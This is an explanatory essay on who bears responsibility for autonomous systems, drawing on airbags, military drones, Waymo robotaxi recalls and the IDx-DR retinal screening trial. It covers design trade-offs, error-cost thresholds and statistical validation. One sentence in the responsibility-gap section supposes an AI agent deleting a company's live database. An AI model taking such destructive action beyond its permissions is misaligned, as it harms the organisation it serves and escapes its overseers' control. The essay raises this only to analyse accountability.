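# Who is responsible when no human is in the loop: design, validation, deployment and update of autonomous systems

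## What "no human in the loop" describes and what it leaves out

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, some weapons and medical devices, trading software, and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by operating other software). People say such a system has "no human in the loop" when it acts and nobody approves or watches the action. The phrase describes only the moment of the action. Before then, people built the system, set limits on what it may do, judged whether it was safe enough and put it to use. Afterwards, they can change or withdraw it. Who is morally and legally responsible for the outcome depends largely on how one treats those decisions.

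### The loop and a person's place in it

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) tentatively traces the word "loop" to control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting machines. A controller repeatedly measures a system's state and adjusts it towards a target. For autonomous systems, the cycle is usually sense, decide, act, where "decide" means only that the software selects one output among several. A robotaxi's sensors register a pedestrian, its software selects a response, the brakes engage, and the cycle starts again.

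A person can have three positions towards this cycle:

- In the loop: a person approves each action before the system takes it.
- On the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Out of the loop: the system acts with neither approval nor a watcher.

Each position has drawbacks. Requiring a person to approve every step slows the system down, and that person may have too little information or too few options for the approval to mean much. A supervisor on the loop can oversee several assembly robots at once, but has to keep track of what they are all doing. A supervisor who trusts the robots too much will step in too rarely. Methnani and colleagues see a case for taking the person out of the loop altogether where people lack the local knowledge or reaction speed to respond well. Their example is a driver-assistance system that overrides the driver when a collision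 threatens.

### Supervision and decision

"No human in the loop" combines two questions that can have opposite answers. The first is how far anyone watches, approves or can interrupt the system while it runs, which is operational supervision. The second is whether upstream decisions, the choices people made before the system acted, shaped what it did. Methnani and colleagues include both by widening the loop to the system's whole life. They argue that development and deployment consist entirely of human decisions and are therefore part of human control.

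When a car airbag fires, humans are at least as far out of the loop as they are with any robotaxi. Nobody could approve the firing in time, because a side airbag typically has to deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a crash, according to Mueller in *Airbags*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Sensors measure how severe the impact is, an algorithm determines whether the bag should fire, and inflators fill it with gas.

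Yet an airbag fires according to a rule that people wrote. A front airbag typically fires for an unbelted occupant in a crash equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 miles per hour. The threshold for a belted occupant is usually about 16 miles per hour, because people judged that the belt alone is likely to give enough protection up to that speed.

In the United States, the manufacturer decides when an airbag deploys. A lawyer whose client had suffered a serious neck injury in a Dodge Caravan crash, in which the airbag did not deploy, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) whether the federal standard set a speed above which an airbag must deploy. Cooke (2008), the agency's chief counsel, answered that it did not. The standard limits the forces on dummies in crash tests but sets no threshold at which the airbag must, or must not, deploy.

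Those decisions helped some people and harmed others. Mueller cites NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved 70,059 lives through 2019, but that their inflation in low-speed crashes killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were infants and children. Regulators then changed the rules. Carmakers began to reduce the energy of front airbags with the 1998 models, and by the 2007 model year all new passenger vehicles needed airbags that adjust to a small occupant or a child seat. Nobody supervised individual deployments before or after these changes, but serious injuries from properly working airbags became rare once the upstream decisions changed.

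People can also correct a system that is already on the road. In September 2016, General Motors announced a recall of nearly 4.3 million vehicles worldwide over a software defect that Fortune (2016) reported was linked to one death and three injuries. According to the recall notice, NHTSA's *General Motors*, certain driving conditions could make the airbag control module start a diagnostic test, during which the front airbags would not deploy in a crash. Dealers reloaded the software for free. The harm came from the system's failure to act when no person was controlling it, and that failure originated in code that people had written and shipped.

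### The case against "levels of autonomy"

A common way to describe a system's autonomy is to give it a level on a scale from full human control to full autonomy. The best-known criticism of this practice is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, and its task force thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, partly because the word made some commanders picture computers "taking uncontrolled action".

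The armed services had spent heavily on defining levels of autonomy and on plans for advancing from one level to the next. The Board thought most of these plans rested on popular versions of a taxonomy from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's early work for NASA. Sheridan wanted to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time in a mission, but his readers treated the taxonomy as a series of stages for development.

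The Board had two main objections. First, a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of work between person and computer can differ between functions and change from one phase to the next. A drone might hold its course without anyone steering but need a person's approval to use its payload, so a single number for the drone describes neither function. Second, the ladder drew attention to the machine and away from the people working with it, which led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to cover the gaps. Where demand for surveillance flights had exceeded what the designers planned for, the Board found it "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one combat air patrol of unmanned aircraft.

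Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers state explicitly which functions they give to the computer and which to a person, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user. This matters for responsibility because designers had often made these decisions implicitly, without examining the consequences. The Board listed avoidable collateral damage among the results, along with failures that others then blamed on "human error".

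The Board also claimed, more broadly, that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that the software contains designed limits on what people have delegated to the computer. It cited the economist Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality, according to which the information, time and algorithms available to a program limit what it can do. The Board inferred from this that a vehicle's designers determine how independent it is.

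### Two dimensions instead of one

The report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), an essay by Bradshaw, Hoffman and two other researchers on human-machine teamwork. They agreed with the Board about levels and went further, calling "autonomous system" a misnomer. The first myth on their list is that autonomy is a single quantity. They divided it into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself and do the task, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

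A machine can have a lot of self-sufficiency and little self-directedness. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their controllers allowed, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle. Engineers build self-sufficiency and testers can measure it, whereas self-directedness is a permission that someone has to grant. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine and answer for the consequences.

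Three more of the myths concern the human in the loop. One is that autonomous systems really are autonomous. A thermostat works without supervision, but only under the conditions its designers assumed, and a household model would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Another is that full autonomy, once achieved, makes collaboration with people unnecessary. The essay points out that experts had crucial roles in the most demanding deployments of its day, including military drones and disaster-inspection robots. The last is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. The essay describes it as barely possible, and this part has aged. Its expectation that machines would remain narrow in their abilities "for the foreseeable future" fits thermostats and rovers better than it fits present AI agents. Its distinction between what a machine can do and what somebody has let it do still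 holds.

### Systems that nobody can call back

The claim that people supervise every autonomous system at some level is harder to defend when no operator can reach the system in time. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves mention NASA's Remote Agent software, which NASA built to direct unmanned spacecraft on distant missions. It was expressly meant for use with people out of the loop, because a command sequence takes too long to travel to the craft and back when a problem is urgent. While the signals are travelling, nobody on Earth can stop what the software is doing. A missile with no data link is a starker case, since nobody can change what it does after launch, however closely they watch. The Board's own list of proven capabilities includes automatic return to base when communications fail, a function designed to work when no operator can reach the aircraft.

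The Board's claim is therefore false if it means that a human watches or can interrupt each action. One could defend it by reading "at some level" as a higher level of command. An officer who cannot recall a missile still oversees the mission, sees where the missile went and decides whether to fire another. This is real supervision, of the same kind as a carmaker's supervision of the airbags it has sold, and it may well prevent a second mistake, but it cannot prevent the first.

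The other half of the claim, the designed limits, still applies to the first missile. If nobody can call a weapon back, people can control it only through what they settle before launch: how long it may search, over what area, what it may strike, and who must approve its use. The Pentagon addressed approval in a directive on autonomous weapons later in 2012. The Board found that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because of the urgency of the wars. Its software contained limits, but nobody had put them through the tests that normally come before use.

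### Four roles and five senses of "responsible"

People in four roles make the upstream decisions. The designer builds the system and sets its limits. The validator judges whether the evidence shows that it is fit for its intended use. The deployer puts it to use in a particular setting, and the maintainer monitors it and changes it. One organisation may hold several of these roles. General Motors, for example, both sold the cars with the faulty airbag software and organised the repair. With an AI agent, one company may train the model while another connects it to a customer database, and each may know little about what the other has checked.

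Calling any of these parties responsible can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the widest kind. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. For example, an airbag fails to fire because the software was faulty, the driving conditions triggered the diagnostic test, and a crash happened during the test. Without any one of these conditions, the others would not be enough, so whoever wrote the faulty code and whoever caused the crash are both causes of the failure.

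Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a safety engineer's duty to look for faults. It concerns what someone should do in future, and people can assign it badly. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A role that requires someone to take over an automated car instantly is not achievable.

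Moral responsibility, on their account, requires that a person caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Liability depends on legal rules. In a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the duty's scope. Strict product liability can arise without fault.

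Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Methnani and colleagues list five settings for it: courts, professional bodies, elected representatives, outside auditors and the public. A person can owe such an explanation and still deserve no blame.

Causation is necessary for blame and, in this scheme, for liability, but it is not sufficient for either, and in practice different people can be responsible in each sense. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona with a safety driver on board to monitor the system. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, so she alone was criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, but they point to well-documented earlier engineering failures and treat the case as one in which the nearest person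 took blame that others also deserved.

### Removed or moved

Without a safety driver in the car, nobody is left to absorb the blame in that way. Some writers conclude that autonomy can remove the responsible person. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, reports the worry that it is hard to hold developers responsible for what such a system does. Philosophers call the resulting absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap. Other writers hold that responsibility has moved to the earlier decisions.

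Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see merit in both positions. They argue that AI agents act faster than people can intercept, and that an agent's behaviour results from a combination of training data, objectives, architecture and live inputs that no single party controls. But they also think the word "autonomous" hides too much human involvement. When an agent deletes a company's live database, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Porter and colleagues argue more firmly that unless responsibility can simply disappear, it must trace back to individuals and institutions across the system's life. Their argument is a good reason to look for such people, but it does not establish that anyone identified could have foreseen or prevented the harm.

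The airbag is an easy case for the view that responsibility moves. Its engineers cannot foresee any particular crash, but they have foreseen the kind of crash and set an explicit threshold for it. The comparison is weaker for machine learning, because developers train a system towards a goal without specifying how to reach it. They may know how often it errs in tests but not which errors it will make next. On one view, the makers can answer for the decision to release a system on that knowledge, even when it fails in a way nobody predicted. The objection is that choosing to take a risk is a different act from the one that later causes harm, and blame for the first does not automatically extend to the second.

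## Design: the choices built in before the system runs

Designers take many of their risks before a system runs. They choose its goals, where it may operate, how much each kind of error matters, what it does when unsure and what it records. Robotaxis provide unusually detailed evidence about these choices because when a company recalls its vehicles, US regulators publish the company's own account of the defect. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several such accounts since late 2025.

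### Objectives that conflict

An objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, put in a form software can pursue. Most systems have several, and someone has to decide which takes priority when two conflict.

Waymo built in features that move its cars out of a bus's way, but it also wanted them to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, but then the software calculated that they were in its way, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

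A Waymo robotaxi could pass a stopped school bus without anyone at Waymo deciding that it should. It was enough that people had designed the car to give making way for the bus more weight than staying still. Waymo's repair removed that priority, but it may not have worked. By November 2026 NHTSA was investigating nearly 3,000 of the cars, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was in place, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

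### Where the system may operate

Designers can also make the task easier by limiting the conditions in which the system operates. A robotaxi company might keep its cars to districts for which it has detailed maps and test data, though this makes the service less useful.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally limited their safety claims to stated conditions. This is inadequate for an autonomous system, because someone or something has to keep it within those conditions, and without a driver that job falls by default to the system itself.

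On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, so in the meantime these restrictions had to make up for a response that the software lacked.

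### The price of each error

Suppose a car's software estimates a probability p that an object ahead is a person. If the car brakes, there is a probability of 1 − p that nobody was there and the stop was needless, at a cost of C_false. If it drives on, there is a probability p that it hits someone, at a cost of C_miss. (This assumes that braking always prevents the collision and driving on always causes it.) On average, braking costs (1 − p) × C_false and driving on costs p × C_miss. Braking is therefore the cheaper choice when

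p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a collision is 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability that an object is a person exceeds 1/20, or 0.05. If a collision is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001. Suppose the probability is 3% and a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm. With the first ratio, the expected harm is 0.57 for driving on and 0.97 for braking, so the car drives on. With the second, the expected harm of driving on is about 30, so the car brakes. The car responds differently to the same evidence because someone gave a collision a different weight.

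The rule is standard. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it to decide which cybersecurity alerts to escalate. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of treating an unnoticed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm, which would put the threshold at about 0.09. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), the decision is whether a donated kidney stays in the usual allocation sequence. The main results there treat wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, but the researchers also ran the analysis with ratios from 0.1 to 9. Testing several ratios is good practice because readers who disagree with the value judgement can see how much it affects the results.

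Engineers can test how often a car brakes for nothing and how often it misses a pedestrian, but testing can't determine how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one injury. The two errors also affect different people, since a miss harms the pedestrian, while a sudden stop affects the passengers and the driver behind.

People can make this choice without noticing. A programmer who leaves the threshold at the common default of 0.5 has treated a collision as no worse than a needless stop. The rule also works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 5 in every 100 objects scored at 5% are people. If 20 in 100 are people, a designer who set the threshold at 0.05 to treat a collision as 19 times as bad as a needless stop has in effect treated it as only 4 times as bad.

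A lower threshold lets the brake prevent more collisions, but it also makes the car more likely to brake hard for a shadow, which can cause a crash from behind. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that makers of automatic emergency braking therefore tune it to give extremely few false alarms and accept more missed collisions. In a simulation in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), when objects crossed the car's path, the emergency brake activated needlessly in about 1% of the harmless trials and failed to activate in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided. Its designers defend this balance because the brake is a last resort behind the car's main driving software. That is reasonable if the main software prevents most of the collisions the brake would miss, so someone has to check whether it does.

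Designers can change the consequences of errors as well as weigh them. *Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a false alarm no longer jolts the passengers or surprises the driver behind. The designer can then set a lower threshold for braking, because a needless stop matters less. Regulators can also take part of the choice away from the designer. The US rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), covers both contact with pedestrians and false activation.

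A real car has to weigh many hazards against each other at once. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had "inappropriately" put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both. The remedy included better recognition and a new order of priorities. Although Waymo delivered it as a software update, the new order changes how much weight the system gives one hazard relative to another.

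### When the system is unsure

Designers must choose a driverless system's fallback in advance, because there is no driver to slow down, look again or ask someone when unsure. The usual fallback is to stop, as Fortune (2025) reported after Waymo cars contributed to traffic jams following a power cut in San Francisco.

The outage, in December 2025, cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and so many requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.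 Requesting confirmation is a sensible fallback for a single car, but it works badly when one event causes many cars to do so at once.

Stopping isn't always possible or safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. The engineers had to analyse the hazards of flying in a mine, which include hitting a wall and, at worst, starting a fire or an explosion. The Waymo car in the flood also had a fallback, which was to slow down, but that was not enough.

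Designers can also give uncertain cases to a person, such as the safety driver in Uber's 2018 test car. Without such a person, designers have to specify what the system should do even when no completely safe option exists.

### Learned systems and the semantic gap

In the braking example, someone wrote down the threshold, but nobody wrote down how to calculate p. That number normally comes from a neural network, which engineers train on large numbers of labelled images. They choose the images, the labels and the target that training should optimise. Training then sets millions of internal values that no engineer chooses individually.

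*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that might put the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might put the probability at 26% and rate a road sign as more likely. If the car brakes only when the probability is above 50%, it would brake on the first frame but not the second, whereas a threshold of 5% would make it brake on both. A low threshold can therefore hide some of the network's instability, but the car would still not brake for a pedestrian to whom the network gives almost no probability.

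Burton and colleagues treat this problem as part of a wider one they call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. They give three causes. The system's environment is too complex and changeable to describe completely. The system itself is complex and hard to predict. It also takes over decisions that used to rely on human interpretation and ethical judgement, such as whether to cross a solid line in the road to get around an obstacle.

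Their medical example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The goal is to cure the patient, but the program works by sorting patients into 750 states using 48 recorded variables and recommending whatever is likely to move them to a higher-scoring state. Patients also lose fluid in ways that nobody can record electronically, so the program might recommend more fluid when a doctor could see that the patient already had too much. The program would then be doing what its designers specified, which was only part of what they wanted.

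Burton and colleagues argue that using machine learning to get around the gap only moves the difficulty. Engineers can supply examples of good behaviour instead of writing rules, but they then have to demonstrate that the system learned what they intended, and they often can't decipher how it reaches its outputs. The usual response is to add a dedicated solution for each awkward case that turns up on the road. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises this approach because each addition makes the car more complex and unusual cases keep appearing.

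All this weakens the claim that a person chose everything the machine does, but the designer still makes choices, including whether to use machine learning. Farrell and colleagues describe this choice as a compromise, since explicit rules are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned methods usually cope better with large and messy problems. One of their case studies, the hospital triage system DAISY, applies rules specified by clinicians, so clinicians can examine its reasoning. A designer who prefers a learned system for such a task can be asked to justify that choice.

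### What a designer can be asked to foresee

Engineers can anticipate the kinds of situation a robotaxi will meet, though they can't list every one. As *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains, the international standard ISO 21448 already covers unreasonable risks that arise without a malfunction, because the system's abilities fall short or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, busy doctors might misuse a program by no longer questioning its advice.

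Burton and colleagues suggest looking for problems at the boundaries of expected behaviour. Designers would use simulation to generate situations in which harm is likely whatever the system does. A team with ethical, technical and legal expertise would judge what the system should do in each situation, compare those judgements with their wider principles and with what is feasible, and revise either side until they are consistent. The team might conclude that the system should do less. This would give the designers more control over what they specify, but it would not settle who is responsible for what happens after the design stage.

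By this standard, Waymo's engineers could have asked what happens when the aim of making way for a school bus conflicts with the duty to stop for it, even though they could hardly have predicted which car would pass which bus. The power cut is a harder case because the confirmation checks had coped with smaller outages, but it is not far-fetched that a large city could lose its traffic lights. Burton and colleagues add that ignorance is no excuse when it results from negligence.

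If a specification permits a harm, a product can pass every check against it and still be dangerous. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, concludes that only the requirement's owner can judge such a flaw in the specification.

### Several designers

One company rarely makes all these choices. In the braking example, a sensor supplier affects how well the car detects a person in the dark, and a data supplier affects which examples of people the network learns from. The carmaker may also start from a base model, a general-purpose network that another company trained, and so inherit choices it can't inspect. The carmaker then sets the threshold for braking. If the car hits a pedestrian after the software estimated a 1% probability that someone was there, any of these companies may have contributed, and each may have delivered what its contract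 required.

The company that combines the parts is best placed to judge whether they suit the car's intended use. It can ask whether the training images include the local weather, or add a second type of sensor to check the first. But it can only ask about weaknesses that its suppliers disclose or its own tests reveal. *What's my role?* recommends defining the role and potential liability of everyone with a safety-related task early in a system's life, so that blame does not fall by default on the nearest operator.

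Outsiders can learn little about this division from Waymo's recall filings. The form has spaces for a component's manufacturer and its place in the supply chain. Waymo left them blank in all three filings and listed its whole driving system, or that system's software, as the component.

### Records

After a self-driving car hits a person, investigators need to know whether the sensors missed the person, the network underestimated the probability that someone was there, the threshold for braking was too high or the brakes responded late. Different people may be responsible for each of these failures. Investigators can tell them apart only if the designers made the car record its sensor data, its estimates and the version of the software it was running.

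In the flood case, Waymo could establish that the car had detected the water, so attention moved from the sensors to the people who had chosen its response. Records also mattered in the school-bus case. The first known incident of a car passing a bus, on 22 September 2025, led to no police citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Its engineers later noticed that such incidents were becoming more frequent and traced them to the August release. They could not have identified this cause from the citations alone.

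A log does not always show why a system behaved as it did. Engineers may see that a network's estimate fell from 83% to 26% between two frames and still be unable to explain the drop.

Regulators and injured people also need access to a company's records to check its explanation. Without it, they have to rely on the company's account of its own design. Waymo owns the cars in these recalls and holds the information about them. After the San Francisco outage, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that the company should be much more forthcoming about that and other incidents.

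## Validation: who vouches for the system, and for what

Waymo's records helped explain faults that its cars had already shown on public roads. A validator has to judge earlier, from whatever evidence exists, whether a system is fit for a stated use. That means choosing the test conditions, defining what counts as a failure, and deciding how much evidence is enough and who accepts the remaining risk. The company that built the system may do all of this itself or share the work with outside assessors and a regulator.

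These choices matter more when nobody will check the system's work later. A doctor who reads every scan after the software does may catch some of its mistakes. Without that doctor, any mistakes that testing misses will affect patients.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system runs n times without a failure, and that the true probability of failure on each run is p. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising the record would be. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

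(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 0.1% after 3,000. A system with a failure rate above the bound would complete every run without failure less than 5% of the time. The rule assumes that the runs resemble each other and future use, so a thousand trips on dry roads provide little evidence of how a vehicle will handle floods. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, so a software change raises the question of whether to retest.

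*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, examines whether a company could show by test-driving alone that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years. When the study was published, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

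The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. By the same method, a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as deadly as human drivers. In that case, 96 people would die during the test.

The level of confidence is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, 64 million clean miles would be enough, whereas 99% would require more than 420 million. Statistics can't determine which level is right, so whoever sets it is deciding how much risk of approving a dangerous car to tolerate.

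Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles before release and would need other kinds of evidence, which might still not establish whether the system is safe.

### What driverless cars have shown since

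Waymo reports that its fleet has now driven almost that far, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. If nobody had died, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

However, Waymo's headline totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether that condition holds. The company says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for these cities, since it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles.

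The evidence on less severe harm is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent, as were crashes in which an airbag deployed. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis covering about 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

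The size of these reductions depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the benchmark is far higher in San Francisco. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be roughly 74%.

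The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but someone might reasonably expect a machine to match a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard in its own collision-avoidance tests. It says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive driving because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way.

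The definition of failure matters just as much. These figures don't count a Waymo car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. They also leave out a Waymo car that contributes to a crash between other vehicles without touching any of them, because police data on human drivers exclude such vehicles too. Waymo also pools data from different software releases to get enough of it. A good average could therefore hide a release that makes one manoeuvre more dangerous, like the one in August 2025.

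Waymo's researchers do the analysis, but they use crash reports that NHTSA requires, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, so the figures don't show how its cars perform in the freeway construction zones they entered in May 2026. The figures also provide no evidence about other companies' cars.

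### A trial with targets set in advance

Most of Waymo's mileage comes from cars already in service, whereas medical regulators often demand results before a system is used. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a result without a clinician reading the images, the first such authorisation for a diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine. A family doctor's practice can take the photographs, get an answer on the spot and refer patients with signs of disease to a specialist.

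The decision rested partly on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care practices, under conditions that matched the intended use. Practice staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the images, staff could try again, and after three failed attempts they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils.

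To check the software's results, certified photographers in the trial took a second set of images, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote. The software was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the experts about whether a patient had more than mild disease. This comparison was demanding because the experts could see damage outside the software's field of view. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study where it and the experts graded the same images.

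Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The plan set a target for each and a lower level that the results had to rule out statistically.

| | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

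IDx-DR passed on both measures. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial is good evidence that the software finds more than three-quarters of cases and weaker evidence that it reaches the target.

Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the disease. The software flagged 173 of them and missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 patients without it. About 1 in 23 of the people it cleared therefore had the disease. The software caught all 16 cases of the most advanced form but missed 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the measure of patient safety, because a false alarm leads only to a specialist's examination. This is the same kind of judgement as weighing a collision against a needless stop, and here someone made it openly and in advance.

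Another 33 patients, 10 of whom had the disease, got no result because their images were too poor. The main figures exclude all 33. Counting the 10 as misses would reduce the sensitivity to about 83%. Excluding these patients is reasonable if the practice refers everyone who gets no result, but then the patient's safety depends on the practice as well as the software.

IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and its founder, Abràmoff, has a stake in the outcome. To address this conflict of interest, the organisers had one outside firm manage the data and monitor the sites. Another locked the software before the trial began, did any maintenance, and kept the images and results from the company until the data were final. The expert readers did not know the software's results. IDx could still influence the trial's design, on which the FDA also advised, but it had little opportunity to change the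 system or the results once the trial began.

The FDA vouched for only a narrow use of IDx-DR. Its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the software to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, names one camera model and warns patients not to rely on it to detect any other disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared 6 of them. It was not meant to detect glaucoma, but a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlargement. Anyone who replaces a full eye examination with IDx-DR accepts a risk that the trial was not designed to measure.

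### The same software under other conditions

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026). The software produced a result for only 63.4% of them, compared with 96.1% in the US trial.

The hospital's staff never widened the patients' pupils and did not retake images that the software had rejected. In the US trial, only 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, so pupil-widening drops and retries probably explain much of the gap. The patients also differed, as many in Karlsburg already had retinopathy and some were children. Staff there used a second type of camera for some patients. People without a result were older on average, in their sixties rather than their forties.

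Neither protocol is simply wrong. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided the drops because these can endanger patients prone to one kind of glaucoma, and because they wanted a procedure that would work without an eye specialist nearby. But a clinic that follows the Karlsburg protocol and relies on the 96.1% figure is using evidence about a different procedure.

Among the Karlsburg patients who did get a result, the software's severity rating matched that of a specialist's examination in 54.2% of cases, was higher in 41.0% and was lower in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overestimates as the safer kind of error. Some of the higher ratings may be correct, because in studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of the disease that the stricter grading standard identified.

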